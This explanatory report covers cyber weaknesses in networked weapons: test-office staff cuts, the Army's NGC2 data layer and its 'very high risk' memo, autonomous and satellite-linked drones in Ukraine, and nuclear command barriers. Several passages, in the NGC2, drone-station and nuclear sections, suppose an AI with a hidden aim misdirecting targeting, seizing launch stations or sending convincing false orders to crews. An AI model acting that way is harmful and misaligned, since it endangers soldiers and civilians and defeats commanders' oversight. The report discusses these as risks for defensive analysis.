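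The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some outside their expertise. They also worried that the armed forces could use faster purchasing routes to avoid legally required tests. By February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 efforts on one such route. GAO concluded that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". It did not identify a weapon where this had happened, but undocumented faults are hard to find.

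A separate American, British and Australian team tests the F-35, and the test office does not explain why its cyber specialists left, so the six missed F-35 tests should not be blamed on Hegseth's order. But the shortage extends beyond the F-35. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more trained red teams and lists skills that cyber testers need more of, including expertise in systems that exchange vital data by radio, as most networked weapons do, and in AI-based methods of attack and defence. The office plans to study the effects of the workforce cuts.

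On 30 July 2026 the test office removed 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a military access card to see them. The Pentagon said it did this because foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". Earlier in the year, officials had also blocked the public release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 for the first time in more than 20 years.

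Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross have demanded an explanation. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. Critics see the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to avoid oversight while the department asks for record budgets.

The Pentagon's worry has some basis, because AI is good at collecting scattered facts. GAO withheld the names of weapons in 2018 for a similar reason. But withdrawing the old reports achieves little, because any competent intelligence service has had years to copy them and POGO, a watchdog group, keeps a public archive. The case for withholding future reports is stronger, since nobody has copied them yet. Even so, the F-35 chapter reports that testers found cyber deficiencies but describes none of them, and documents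 like it would let outsiders check whether the six postponed tests ever took place.

### General Stanton's "factor of ten"

On 10 September 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, told a conference in Washington that the military had put off maintaining its networks for three decades "to our potential peril". DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026) also quotes him as saying that the number of zero-day vulnerabilities had multiplied "by a factor of ten". These are flaws that attackers can exploit before the software's makers know about them or have a fix, so the figure does not measure attacks or break-ins to weapons.

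The article gives no starting date or original number, and does not say whose software he meant. The count could rise without software getting worse, because AI tools may be finding flaws that were there all along. That would help defenders too if they could make repairs quickly enough, but this is hard with weapons because testing a single update can take months.

Stanton's other point may matter more. Defenders used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities, he said, but AI can now chain together flaws that look insignificant to achieve a serious effect. GAO described such chains in 2018, but AI agents that can already break into real networks could make them much easier to find. It would then be unsafe for a programme office with 20 known weaknesses to fix the worst two and leave the rest for later.

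Military cyber officials want their own AI agents to keep up with such attacks, and Stanton agrees that static defences will fail. But he said he would not let anyone run an agent on his network without understanding what it was doing. He gave the example of an infantryman under fire with a software-defined radio. If a defensive agent changed a network setting for reasons nobody understood, it could cut off the soldier's communications as effectively as an enemy could.

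## The US Army's new command network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a network that the US Army is building to connect its soldiers, sensors, vehicles and weapons. The Army has long used separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace, so an officer who wants to know whether a battery has shells and whether a friendly helicopter is in the way may have to check all three. NGC2 replaces these systems with shared data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026).

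The network has four layers, which GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) describes along with the money the Army requested for each.

| Layer | What it does | Request for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Moves data by radio and satellite | $1,742 million |
| Infrastructure | Stores and processes data, in the cloud or on computers in the field | $1,211 million |
| Data | Gives every application a common source of data | $140 million |
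| Application | Provides the programs that soldiers and commanders use | $215 million |

The data layer gets only about 4 per cent of the money, but the Army calls it "the heart of NGC2". Anduril, which also makes one of the Air Force's new uncrewed jets, leads the work on it with software called Lattice. Palantir, a data analytics company, supplies its Foundry platform, and Raft supplies tools that convert data from one form to another. The attraction for the Army, according to Anduril in Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army’s next-gen battlefield command system* (2026), is that it can add a new sensor, application or weapon without rebuilding everything underneath.

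### From a sensor to a gun

Suppose a small drone films a vehicle behind a ridge. The transport layer carries the video to a computer in the field, and the data layer makes it available to any application that needs it, which may include an AI model that looks for targets. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes exercises in Colorado in which the 4th Infantry Division trained models to review sensor data and nominate targets, and the commander then decided whether to order a fire mission. Other applications can use the same data to show where friendly troops and aircraft are.

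If the commander approves, the network's artillery software sends the order to the soldiers who direct the guns, and a crew loads and fires a howitzer. Anduril says soldiers fired 26 live missions this way in 2025, "firing digitally in seconds" while crews with the older system struggled with delays. Anduril is describing its own product, but some speed-up is plausible.

An order to move takes a similar path. Headquarters enters it once, and it appears on soldiers' tablets, which also show friendly forces, vehicles and buildings.

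People still approve the strike and fire the gun, but they rely on the data layer for what they know about the target. If an intruder changed the recorded position of a friendly unit, the false position could appear in the targeting application, the airspace application and the commander's map, and an officer who compared them would find that they agreed. The older, clumsier arrangement partly avoided this problem.

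### The memo of 5 September 2025

In 2025 Anduril won a $100 million contract to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies. It boasted that the prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks later. On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official in charge of authorising the prototype, signed an internal memo about its security. *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, by Pomerleau for Breaking Defense, revealed the memo about four weeks later. Reuters also saw the memo and gave more detail in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, published by BNN Bloomberg.

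Chiulli wrote in a memo that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary would gain "persistent undetectable access" to it.

Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance or job. An intruder who stole any one account could therefore read all that data. Reuters does not report whether ordinary users could also change it, which would have let an intruder mislead other users.

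The system kept no log of what users did, whereas operators in GAO's 2018 audit of weapons often had logs but failed to read them. Even if the Army had discovered an intruder, it would have had trouble working out what the intruder had copied or altered, and might have had to distrust everything on the system.

The platform also hosted applications from outside companies without the Army having assessed the applications' security. One contained 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 flaws still awaiting assessment, some of which may well have turned out to be harmless. A serious flaw in an application, or an altered update from its supplier, could let an intruder in without a stolen account.

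These weaknesses are worse in combination. An intruder could get in through a flawed application and use the unrestricted access to reach everything else, with no logs to show what they did there. The reports describe no break-in, though, and the Army had not used the prototype in war. Chiulli partly blamed the weaknesses on "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight".

### The replies

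Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army and the vendor sort through and mitigate the weaknesses. The Army's most important claim, that it quickly fixed the problems, is thinly sourced. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports Garciga's account that the Army addressed the issues immediately. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, which summarizes other outlets' coverage, is more specific. It reports that Garciga said most problems were resolved within days or weeks and one application still needed work.

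Anduril said the memo was "an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program". Palantir said "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform".

Anduril more or less concedes in its reply that the memo was right in early September. Palantir's reply may be true but do little to answer the memo's main complaints, which were about how the whole system handled users and outside applications.

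None of the three replies appears to have independent public confirmation, and all come from organisations that would be embarrassed if the problems had lasted. Some quick fixes are easy to believe, because a team can switch on logging or remove a bad application in days. Restricting each user to the data they need takes longer, because somebody has to label the data and decide who may see it. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, still described this kind of control as a goal in October 2025 (GovCIO Media, *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*). He was talking about Army data in general, so NGC2 may have been ahead of the rest.

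Later official testing does not settle the matter. GAO examined how well the Army was responding to users' needs and whether it could afford to expand the system. It also described the Army test command's evaluation of an exercise in January and February 2026. The testers found progress in all four layers but listed a review of the system's vulnerabilities as work for future events.

### From two prototypes to one data layer

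While Anduril worked with the 4th Infantry Division, Lockheed Martin was building a different data layer for the Hawaii-based 25th. Both divisions held large exercises in May 2026. The 4th spread more than 160 field computers and 2,500 devices across two training areas in Colorado and faced simulated cyber and electronic attacks. The 25th linked sensors, artillery and airspace control while working from Hawaii, the Philippines and the continental United States at once. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) describes the 4th as "fighting through" the attacks but gives no details of what the attackers tried or achieved.

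On 22 June the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer for both divisions. Lockheed still fits the system to the 25th's needs, but the two designs will now converge. The Army made the award under an agreement that lets it buy up to $20 billion of Anduril's products over ten years, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline*.

The final test of the prototype was a mock battle in the Mojave Desert in July, with about 10,000 soldiers. Joseph Welch, the official in charge of the Army's command systems, said that soldiers carried out more than 2,000 fire missions and that the time to target ranged from minutes to seconds. He also said connections stayed strong under constant interference, according to AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026). But in DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026), soldiers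 said that connections failed fairly often, that hardware overheated and that some applications did not show all the data they needed. A few kept an antenna working by cooling it with a T-shirt soaked in iced water.

The battle tested the network's ability to handle heavy traffic better than its ability to keep out intruders. Simulation staff generated messages from imaginary units to produce realistic traffic. According to Borgeson (2026), in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, the staff hoped to model "non-kinetic effects", which include jamming and hacking, more fully by the next experiment.

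The Army declared NGC2 "ready to scale" anyway. On 30 September it gave Anduril another contract, worth $162.8 million at first and up to $1.8 billion over five years. In October it announced $93.6 million for nine companies to write applications that will run on the common layer (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

I Corps, which commands troops across the Indo-Pacific, is the first corps to receive all four layers, starting with software deliveries in October. III Armored Corps in Texas is getting the transport and infrastructure layers first (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). The Army hopes to finish equipping I Corps by the end of fiscal 2027, but the corps's commander told reporters that the pace depends on resources (Ceder, 2026, *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander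 says*). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. GAO found no detailed schedule for meeting that date and no estimate of the total cost.

### New rules for vendors

By August 2026 the Army was describing a much stricter system than the one in Chiulli's memo. In Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, officials said they had excluded vendors that could not meet the security requirements. Every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers use it, and security teams keep scanning it afterwards. Army Cyber Command has assessed the network's defences during the exercises and passed its findings to the developers.

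In one recent test, monitoring tools detected an application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. If this happened as described, the Army can now see at least some of what happens inside the platform, which Chiulli said it could not do.

The rules address the complaint about unchecked applications. Officials said less about who can see what, but they did say that soldiers had struggled to type long passwords in combat gloves inside moving vehicles, so vendors changed the tablets to require a single login, with further checks in the background. This is sensible, since soldiers will find ways round a security measure they can't use in a fight. But if an enemy captures a tablet with its owner still logged in, the Army relies more on those background checks.

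All of this comes from the Army itself, as did the replies to the memo. This account is more detailed than those replies and includes a specific event, the quarantine, but nobody outside the Army has published a test of the new controls.

### One layer, many weapons

The Army increasingly expects anything it buys to connect to NGC2. An official says in the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* that the first question about a new sensor is "does it talk to NGC2?", and that nobody asked this a year and a half earlier. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) explains that the Pentagon also wants all the services to share data so that the best-placed shooter takes the shot. A network that does this has to track the shooters and send them targets, and an intruder who controlled it could do the same.

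If logistics and artillery software run on separate systems, someone who breaks into one still has to find a way into the other. Having two data layers also offers some protection, because a flaw in Anduril's might not exist in Lockheed's. The June award gives up much of this protection so that units can share data and software more easily. Keeping an intruder from moving between logistics and artillery software depends on how well the Army restricts each user and application, so the memo's finding on access seems more serious than its counts of flaws in code.

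There are limits to what an intruder could do. A howitzer still needs a crew to fire it. Uncrewed weapons would offer less of this protection, and the July exercise included drones and autonomous vehicles. Unreliable connections hinder intruders as well as commanders. Some soldiers in the exercise were still learning to use their tablets, so they kept maps on whiteboards, which an intruder could not alter remotely.

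An AI tool would not have to break into NGC2 if the Army gave it access. The Army is designing the network so that it can add new AI models quickly and soldiers can adjust them in the field. A model that nominates targets needs data from many sensors, and its suggestions go straight to the officers who order strikes. If several divisions used the same model, an error or a hidden aim in it could affect all of them. The commander's approval is the main safeguard, but it is weak when targeting takes only seconds.

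A shared layer does help defenders, because a security team can watch one platform much more easily than a dozen old systems with separate logs, and can fix a flaw once for everyone. An account that starts opening files from every brigade should stand out. A shared layer probably makes clumsy intrusions easier to catch and successful ones much worse, particularly if the intruder gains control of the monitoring tools. An intruder who could order a quarantine could use it to shut down the artillery software during a battle.

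Monitoring of this kind is less useful against an AI model that the Army itself has installed. Reading every sensor feed in a division would be normal behaviour for a model that looks for targets. To catch it giving bad advice, someone would have to check the targets it nominates against evidence from outside the system, such as a report from a scout who can see the location.

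## Drones in the war in Ukraine

Soldiers in Ukraine use networked weapons every day, in far greater numbers than the US Army uses in its exercises. Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from an onboard camera. An FPV drone usually carries an explosive and crashes into its target, so each attack uses up a drone.

Hubina (2025) reports that Ukraine's armed forces obtained 3 million first-person-view (FPV) drones in 2025, almost two and a half times the 2024 total. The Defence Ministry plans production of more than 7 million drones of all kinds in 2026, up from just over 4 million (Wall, 2026). The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2026) gives a higher figure of more than 8 million FPV drones a year, but this is what the industry could make with enough money and parts.

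Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores, Announce Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that the ministry also counted 819,737 successful strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025, or about 2,250 a day, all confirmed on video. Even if FPV drones had carried out all of those strikes, fewer than three in ten of the 3 million delivered would have hit anything. Some of the rest were presumably still in storage, but many were lost on the way, often to jamming.

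### How people control the drones

An ordinary FPV drone uses radio to send video to its pilot and receive commands. Both armies jam these signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The radio signals can also reveal the pilot's location.

Russia was the first to use fibre-optic drones on a large scale. The drone unreels a thin cable as it flies, and the cable carries video and commands that a jammer can't block. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) cites the military researcher Rob Lee's estimate that 30 to 50 per cent of the FPV drones in some Russian units were fibre-guided, against about 15 per cent on the Ukrainian side. Ukraine has been catching up. It delivered 92 per cent as many fibre-optic drones in less than four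 months as in the whole previous year, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front*. The cable also makes a drone harder to hack, because an intruder would need access to the cable or the equipment at either end.

Drones can also relay each other's signals in a mesh network, which extends the range of a radio link and gives it other routes if one fails. Russia began doing this in 2025.

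Ukraine uses satellites to control drones on longer flights. Soldiers mount a dish for Starlink, or for its military version, Starshield, on the drone, and a pilot far away steers it by video. According to Reuters' *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?*, Starshield receivers are "largely impervious to radio jamming" and let pilots hit moving targets such as supply trucks and trains well behind the front.

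Finally, software on the drone can do some or all of the pilot's work, so the drone may not need a link.

### Why jamming moves decisions on board

Both sides now routinely use what soldiers call last-mile autonomy. The pilot finds and marks a target, and software holds the lock and steers for the last few seconds, even if jamming has cut the radio link. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a small unit for this, the TFL-1, which has its own camera. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that the unit takes over for the last 500 metres in the company's Lupynis drone. The company says the unit costs from $150, adds 10 to 20 per cent to the price of a drone and makes hits two to five times as likely. A manufacturer's figures deserve some scepticism, but if they are even roughly right, the unit makes each hit much cheaper.

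In September 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. This increase is hard to interpret without the starting number. The ministry was also testing new products that month. To pass, a drone had to lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls.

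Flying without a link protects a drone from intruders in flight, but the pilot can't call it off if, say, a civilian car pulls up beside the target. With last-mile autonomy, the pilot loses that ability only during the final approach, which takes 25 seconds for a drone covering 500 metres at 20 metres a second. A drone that searches for its own target may act on a decision a human made half an hour earlier.

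Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that an AI-guided weapon could pick a target based on faulty sensor data and the operator might not be able to override it in time. If a drone has no link to its operator, the operator can't override it at all.

A fibre-optic drone receives commands through a cable, so it resists jamming while still letting its pilot turn it away at the last moment. The cable limits the drone's range and may snag or break, so fibre suits attacks near the front better than attacks on a distant city. Satellite links reach further but depend on whoever runs the satellites.

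### Who can cut the satellite link

Russian cyberattacks helped cripple Ukraine's communications in the first days of the 2022 invasion, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Musk factor* (2025). Starlink terminals began arriving within days. Nobody has an exact count of how many Ukraine's forces use, but Ukrainska Pravda's *Satellite blackmail* (2025) cites an estimate by Serhiy Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications expert, of up to 100,000 by early 2025.

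The new link was much harder for Russia to disrupt, but SpaceX, the American company that runs it, could switch it off. Three people familiar with the order told Reuters that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, ordered a cut in coverage over part of the front in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Reuters' *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022* reports that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed, although Ukraine later took the town. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but did not say what was wrong with it. Musk had earlier written that SpaceX would never switch off Starlink in Ukraine.

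In February 2023 SpaceX said publicly that it had asked Ukraine to stop using Starlink to operate drones. Russian troops were using smuggled or otherwise unauthorised terminals by then or soon after, until a whitelist of registered terminals cut them off in February 2026. CBS News' *Elon Musk's Starlink and Starshield, and what they mean to Ukraine* (2026) credits that cut-off with a Ukrainian gain of more than 150 square miles, which is a lot to attribute to one cause.

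On 13 October 2026, Ukrainian drones began to lose their Starshield connection when they flew too fast. Strike drones with Starshield dishes cruise at 160 kilometres an hour or more, but some units reported losing the link at 90, and drones crashed. Ordinary Starlink was no substitute because it stops working at about 70. The speed limits also hampered the fast interceptors that protect Ukrainian cities from Russia's jet-powered attack drones.

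Accounts differ on how long the Starshield disruption lasted. Yevhen Karas, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, described a one-day shutdown that caused his unit to lose several drones and some missions, according to NDTV's *SpaceX Starshield Satellite*. Kyiv Independent's *Starshield operations restored to speeds of more than 400 km/h* says the Defence Ministry did not report a full recovery until 24 October, when it measured a stable connection at more than 400 kilometres an hour.

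Nobody has admitted ordering the Starshield limits. Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, but CBS News and the Wall Street Journal reported that Musk was behind it. Musk said the US military and ultimately the president decide such limits. President Trump and his defence secretary denied involvement. Musk also accused Ukraine of breaking the commercial service's terms by using it for offensive strikes, according to The Indian Express's *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine’s drone warfare vulnerability* (2026). A US senator has asked the Pentagon who gave the order.

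A change of settings on a network that Russia has largely failed to jam disabled drones along the whole front. There is no sign that hackers were involved, but the drones' pilots could not tell who had made the change. An intruder in the network operator's systems, or an AI trusted to manage the network, could presumably do the same. This would only disable drones, not steer them, and there are no reports of an outsider steering one in any of these episodes.

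### How far machines choose targets

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia without transmitting any radio signals. One hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men.

A New York Times investigation concluded that the drone had chosen its final target without a pilot. The evidence is unusually good for a claim of this kind, although it comes mostly from Ukrainian officials. The drones had cameras but no antennas to reach an operator. Investigators recovered the onboard computers, which were not encrypted, and could read the terrain pictures that the drones used to navigate and the code that listed their targets, which included propane tanks. The previous generation of AI-guided drones required a pilot to confirm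 the target, according to Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei*, but the ones that Russia tested on Zaporizhzhia between May and July did not.

Reports differ on how much the software decided. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that operators directed the aircraft to a particular petrol station and the software picked an object there at the end of the flight. Hindustan Times reports that they sent it to an area to find anything that matched its training. In both accounts, people chose the area and the kind of target, and the software chose the specific tank. That is enough to make the drone an autonomous weapon under the usual definition, but it is much less than deciding whom to fight.

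It is also unclear whether the choice of target caused any deaths, because the drone hit a building on its way to the target. A human pilot could have crashed into the same wall, but might also have seen the wall or the people and turned away.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, called this the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. Ukrainian quadcopters had already killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. He added that Ukraine had recently tested its own fully autonomous system on fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea.

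A drone without a radio link can't be jammed, so defenders in Zaporizhzhia have tried to confuse its camera. They have put up roughly 240 miles of netting and propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks so that the software won't recognise the tanks. This misdirection is crude and needs no computer. Research by Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggests that it should succeed at least sometimes, because image recognition often gets much worse when a scene differs from its training data, even in ways a person would ignore. But a drone that fails to recognise a propane tank may hit something else.

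Western companies are working on similar weapons. In a Swedish demonstration in early 2026, a cheap attack drone from the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors found several vehicles, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The Swedish start-up Scaleout supplied the software. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission less than 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. People had set the mission's limits in advance, a person pressed a button to start it, and a pilot stood by to take over. The drone also relied on a map drawn by people (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*).

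Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) explains how such a choice works, using a trial at −18°C that Tom's Hardware treats as a separate event. The steps are simple enough to run on a small computer on the drone:

1. An image-recognition model looks at each video frame and labels any vehicle it knows, such as a missile launcher, a command vehicle or a radar vehicle.
2. The program works out how far away the vehicle is from its apparent size in the picture and its known real size. One frame may be wrong by up to 5 per cent of the distance, so the program averages many frames, giving more weight to confident ones, until the error falls to one or two metres.
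3. A formula gives each vehicle a score, using criteria that people can set for the mission, and the drone goes after the highest.
4. If the vehicle disappears from view, the drone flies to where it last saw it and keeps looking. Once it finds the vehicle again, it steers straight towards it.

The program chooses the target only by applying someone's formula to whatever it detects. Like the Harpy's simpler program, it has no wider aims. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, made a similar point when he told NPR that his company's software differs from the kind that powers Claude, a general-purpose AI model. A capable AI that wanted to use such a drone would have to change the formula, the map or the image model before launch.

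Calling the Swedish drone "NATO-backed" overstates NATO's involvement. NATO's DIANA programme, which supports start-ups, gave Scaleout 100,000 euros, training and access to test sites. The money was for a reconnaissance project, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025). When the reports were published, NATO had not ordered the weapon and nobody had used it in combat.

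### Shared parts

The Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia and the Swedish test drone both used a Jetson Orin, a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. Prices start at $249, and most buyers are students and robotics developers. Ukrainian investigators have found Jetson Orins in four families of Russian weapons, including a cruise missile. Nvidia says it doesn't sell them in Russia and can't track them once resellers have them. Ukraine estimates that about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

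Neither side can access the other's drones just because both use the same computer. A Jetson with no antenna cannot be accessed remotely in flight. A supplier could in theory tamper with the boards before they were sold on, but it would have trouble predicting which ones would end up in missiles rather than in civilian products such as students' robots.

Shared software seems a more promising target. The Fourth Law's unit bolts on to other companies' drones. *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, 2026) cites the head of the company's test team as saying that fitting the unit to different models is one of the team's main duties. Janes reports that Nemyx, a program made by the software company Auterion, ran ten drones from three manufacturers, one of them Ukrainian, in a live demonstration in Munich in December 2025. One error or hidden change in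 such software could affect every drone that uses it, as with the American software that runs on several types of aircraft.

Updates could spread a change even faster. Scaleout says its system can send new image models to "entire swarms of drones without manual intervention". It can also let each battalion train a model on its own data, then merge the changes and send them back to every unit. If one battalion meets a new kind of camouflage, the drones in all the others learn to recognise it. An intruder who corrupted one battalion's training could therefore degrade every unit's drones. It would be difficult to notice that a model had stopped recognising one type of vehicle, since crews expect their drones to miss things.

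Ukraine's fragmented drone market offers some protection, because an intruder who broke into one manufacturer would reach only a fraction of the drones at the front. More than 160 companies make FPV drones there, and the Defence Ministry approved 413 drone systems for use in the first half of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine approves more than two new drone systems a day this year* (2026). But using many different systems makes it harder and more expensive to train pilots and stock spare parts, so the army is under pressure to adopt fewer, more common systems, much as the US Army was with its data layer.

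### What a drone still needs from people

None of this software can do the physical work of preparing an FPV drone for an attack. People have to build the drone, carry it to the front, charge it, attach a warhead and set it down somewhere it can take off. The drone doesn't come back, so they have to repeat this work for every attack. Ukraine's 2,250 strikes a day therefore depended on a very large number of people, most of whom weren't pilots.

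Automating the flying removes little of this work. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed what it said was one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones. Nobody has independently verified the claim, and even if it is true, someone still had to prepare the drones.

An automated launch station would remove more of the work. This is a box that stores drones, keeps them charged and releases them on command, so no crew has to be nearby. The table shows roughly how the work would change.

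| Task | Without a station | With a station |
|---|---|---|
| Making and delivering drones | Factory workers and drivers | The same people |
| Attaching warheads | Soldiers, usually not long before launch | Soldiers, perhaps weeks before launch |
| Charging batteries | The drone crew | The station, while it has power |
| Loading maps and target descriptions | The crew or a technician | A technician, or an update over a network |
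| Launching | The crew | A remote command |
| Repairs and restocking | Technicians and soldiers | The same people, on visits to the station |

In a network of loaded drone stations, people still do most of the work, but they do it in advance and don't have to agree to any particular attack. A soldier may fit a warhead weeks before launch without knowing where the drone will go. An AI that gained control of a crewed drone unit's software would still have to get the crew to launch a drone, perhaps by sending them a convincing false order. If it gained control of a network of loaded stations, it might only need to send the launch command.

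Access to the stations would be enough only once, however, because an intruder would have only the drones already loaded, and the owners would be unlikely to refill the stations afterwards. The owners could also make the first salvo harder by storing warheads separately or by fitting a safety pin that has to be pulled out by hand, but an army under attack would then need a soldier there to pull it.

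## Nuclear command and control

A safety pin that a soldier has to pull by hand is a simple barrier against a false launch command. American nuclear weapons have many more barriers, which several people have to remove in order. But removing them can't take too long, because the president's order has to get through within minutes, even during an attack.

"Nuclear command, control and communications" is the official name for the sensors, computers, communication links and people that warn of an attack and carry the order to use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that the American version has 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

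### From a warning to a launch

If a country fired missiles at the United States, satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations would pass the data to the Pentagon's command centre; to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for nuclear forces; and to NORAD in Colorado, which warns the United States and Canada of attack. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes what would happen next.

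Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command tell their commanders how confident they are that the attack is real. About ten minutes after the launch, radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland or Britain may detect the missiles too. The military uses the term "dual phenomenology" for comparing two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. The president may feel forced to decide before the radar data arrives.

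Meanwhile, officers bring increasingly senior people into an emergency conference, and eventually the president. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call the president immediately. Only the president can order a nuclear strike, and no adviser has a veto. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces, analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide.

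A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase containing secure communications equipment and a short menu of prepared strikes. In a process that could take one minute, the president proves his identity with a code on a plastic card, and the Pentagon's command centre then turns his order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. The message includes the strike plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the missiles.

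Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. When a launch order arrives, each crew takes a sealed card from a safe, compares its codes with those in the order, enters the number of the strike plan into a computer and unlocks the missiles. The two officers then turn their keys at the same moment, which counts as one vote to launch. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if the other six officers refused. They could launch two minutes after the order arrived. A submarine needs about 15 minutes to launch its missiles, and reportedly four officers must take part. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

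### What stops an unauthorised launch

Most of the barriers have both a physical part and a part that depends on software or electronics.

| Barrier | Physical part | Part that depends on software or electronics |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person rule | Officers turn keys together | Equipment registers the keys and counts the votes |
| Coded locks | A mechanism on the weapon blocks its use | The right code releases the mechanism |
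| Authenticated orders | Crews keep sealed code cards in safes, and the president has a card | A machine generates the president's code, and computers encrypt and send the order |
| Isolated networks | Equipment has no connection to the internet | Staff still have to load programs and updates |

Software alone can't open a safe or turn a key. To get a crew to do these things, an intruder would have to send an order whose codes matched the crew's sealed card, and would also need the codes that unlock the missiles.

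President Clinton reportedly lost his nuclear codes for months. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card carrying his codes in a pocket, and the FBI recovered it from a bin. But a thief could use the card only to claim to be the president. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if an order came unexpectedly, he would first ask his own operations centre what was happening. Officers would have much less time for such questions if they already believed that missiles were on the way.

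Knight-Boyle rates the chance of a launch without a presidential order as extremely low, and the number of separate barriers supports her estimate. However, none stops a genuine order based on a false belief, like the one in Kabul. An intruder or a faulty AI could therefore do harm without launching anything, by causing a false warning, cutting a communications link or giving bad advice.

### False warnings

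On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused false warnings twice within a week by putting incorrect missile counts into the messages NORAD sent to other headquarters. In each case officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected no attack.

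The sensors worked properly in all of these incidents. The faults were in the machines that combined or relayed their data, and no hacker was involved, so isolation from the internet would not have helped. An AI that merged satellite and radar data into one assessment would do the same job as those machines. If it made an error, two independent kinds of sensor would seem to agree when they did not, unless officers still had the time to check the original data and were in the habit of doing so.

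Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early warning is already partly automatic. AI could improve how computers process, verify and present the data. A good program might well have noticed in 1980 that the reported numbers of missiles made no sense. But nobody has records of a real nuclear missile attack to train a model on, so its makers would have to rely on tests and simulations and would not know how it would perform in a real attack.

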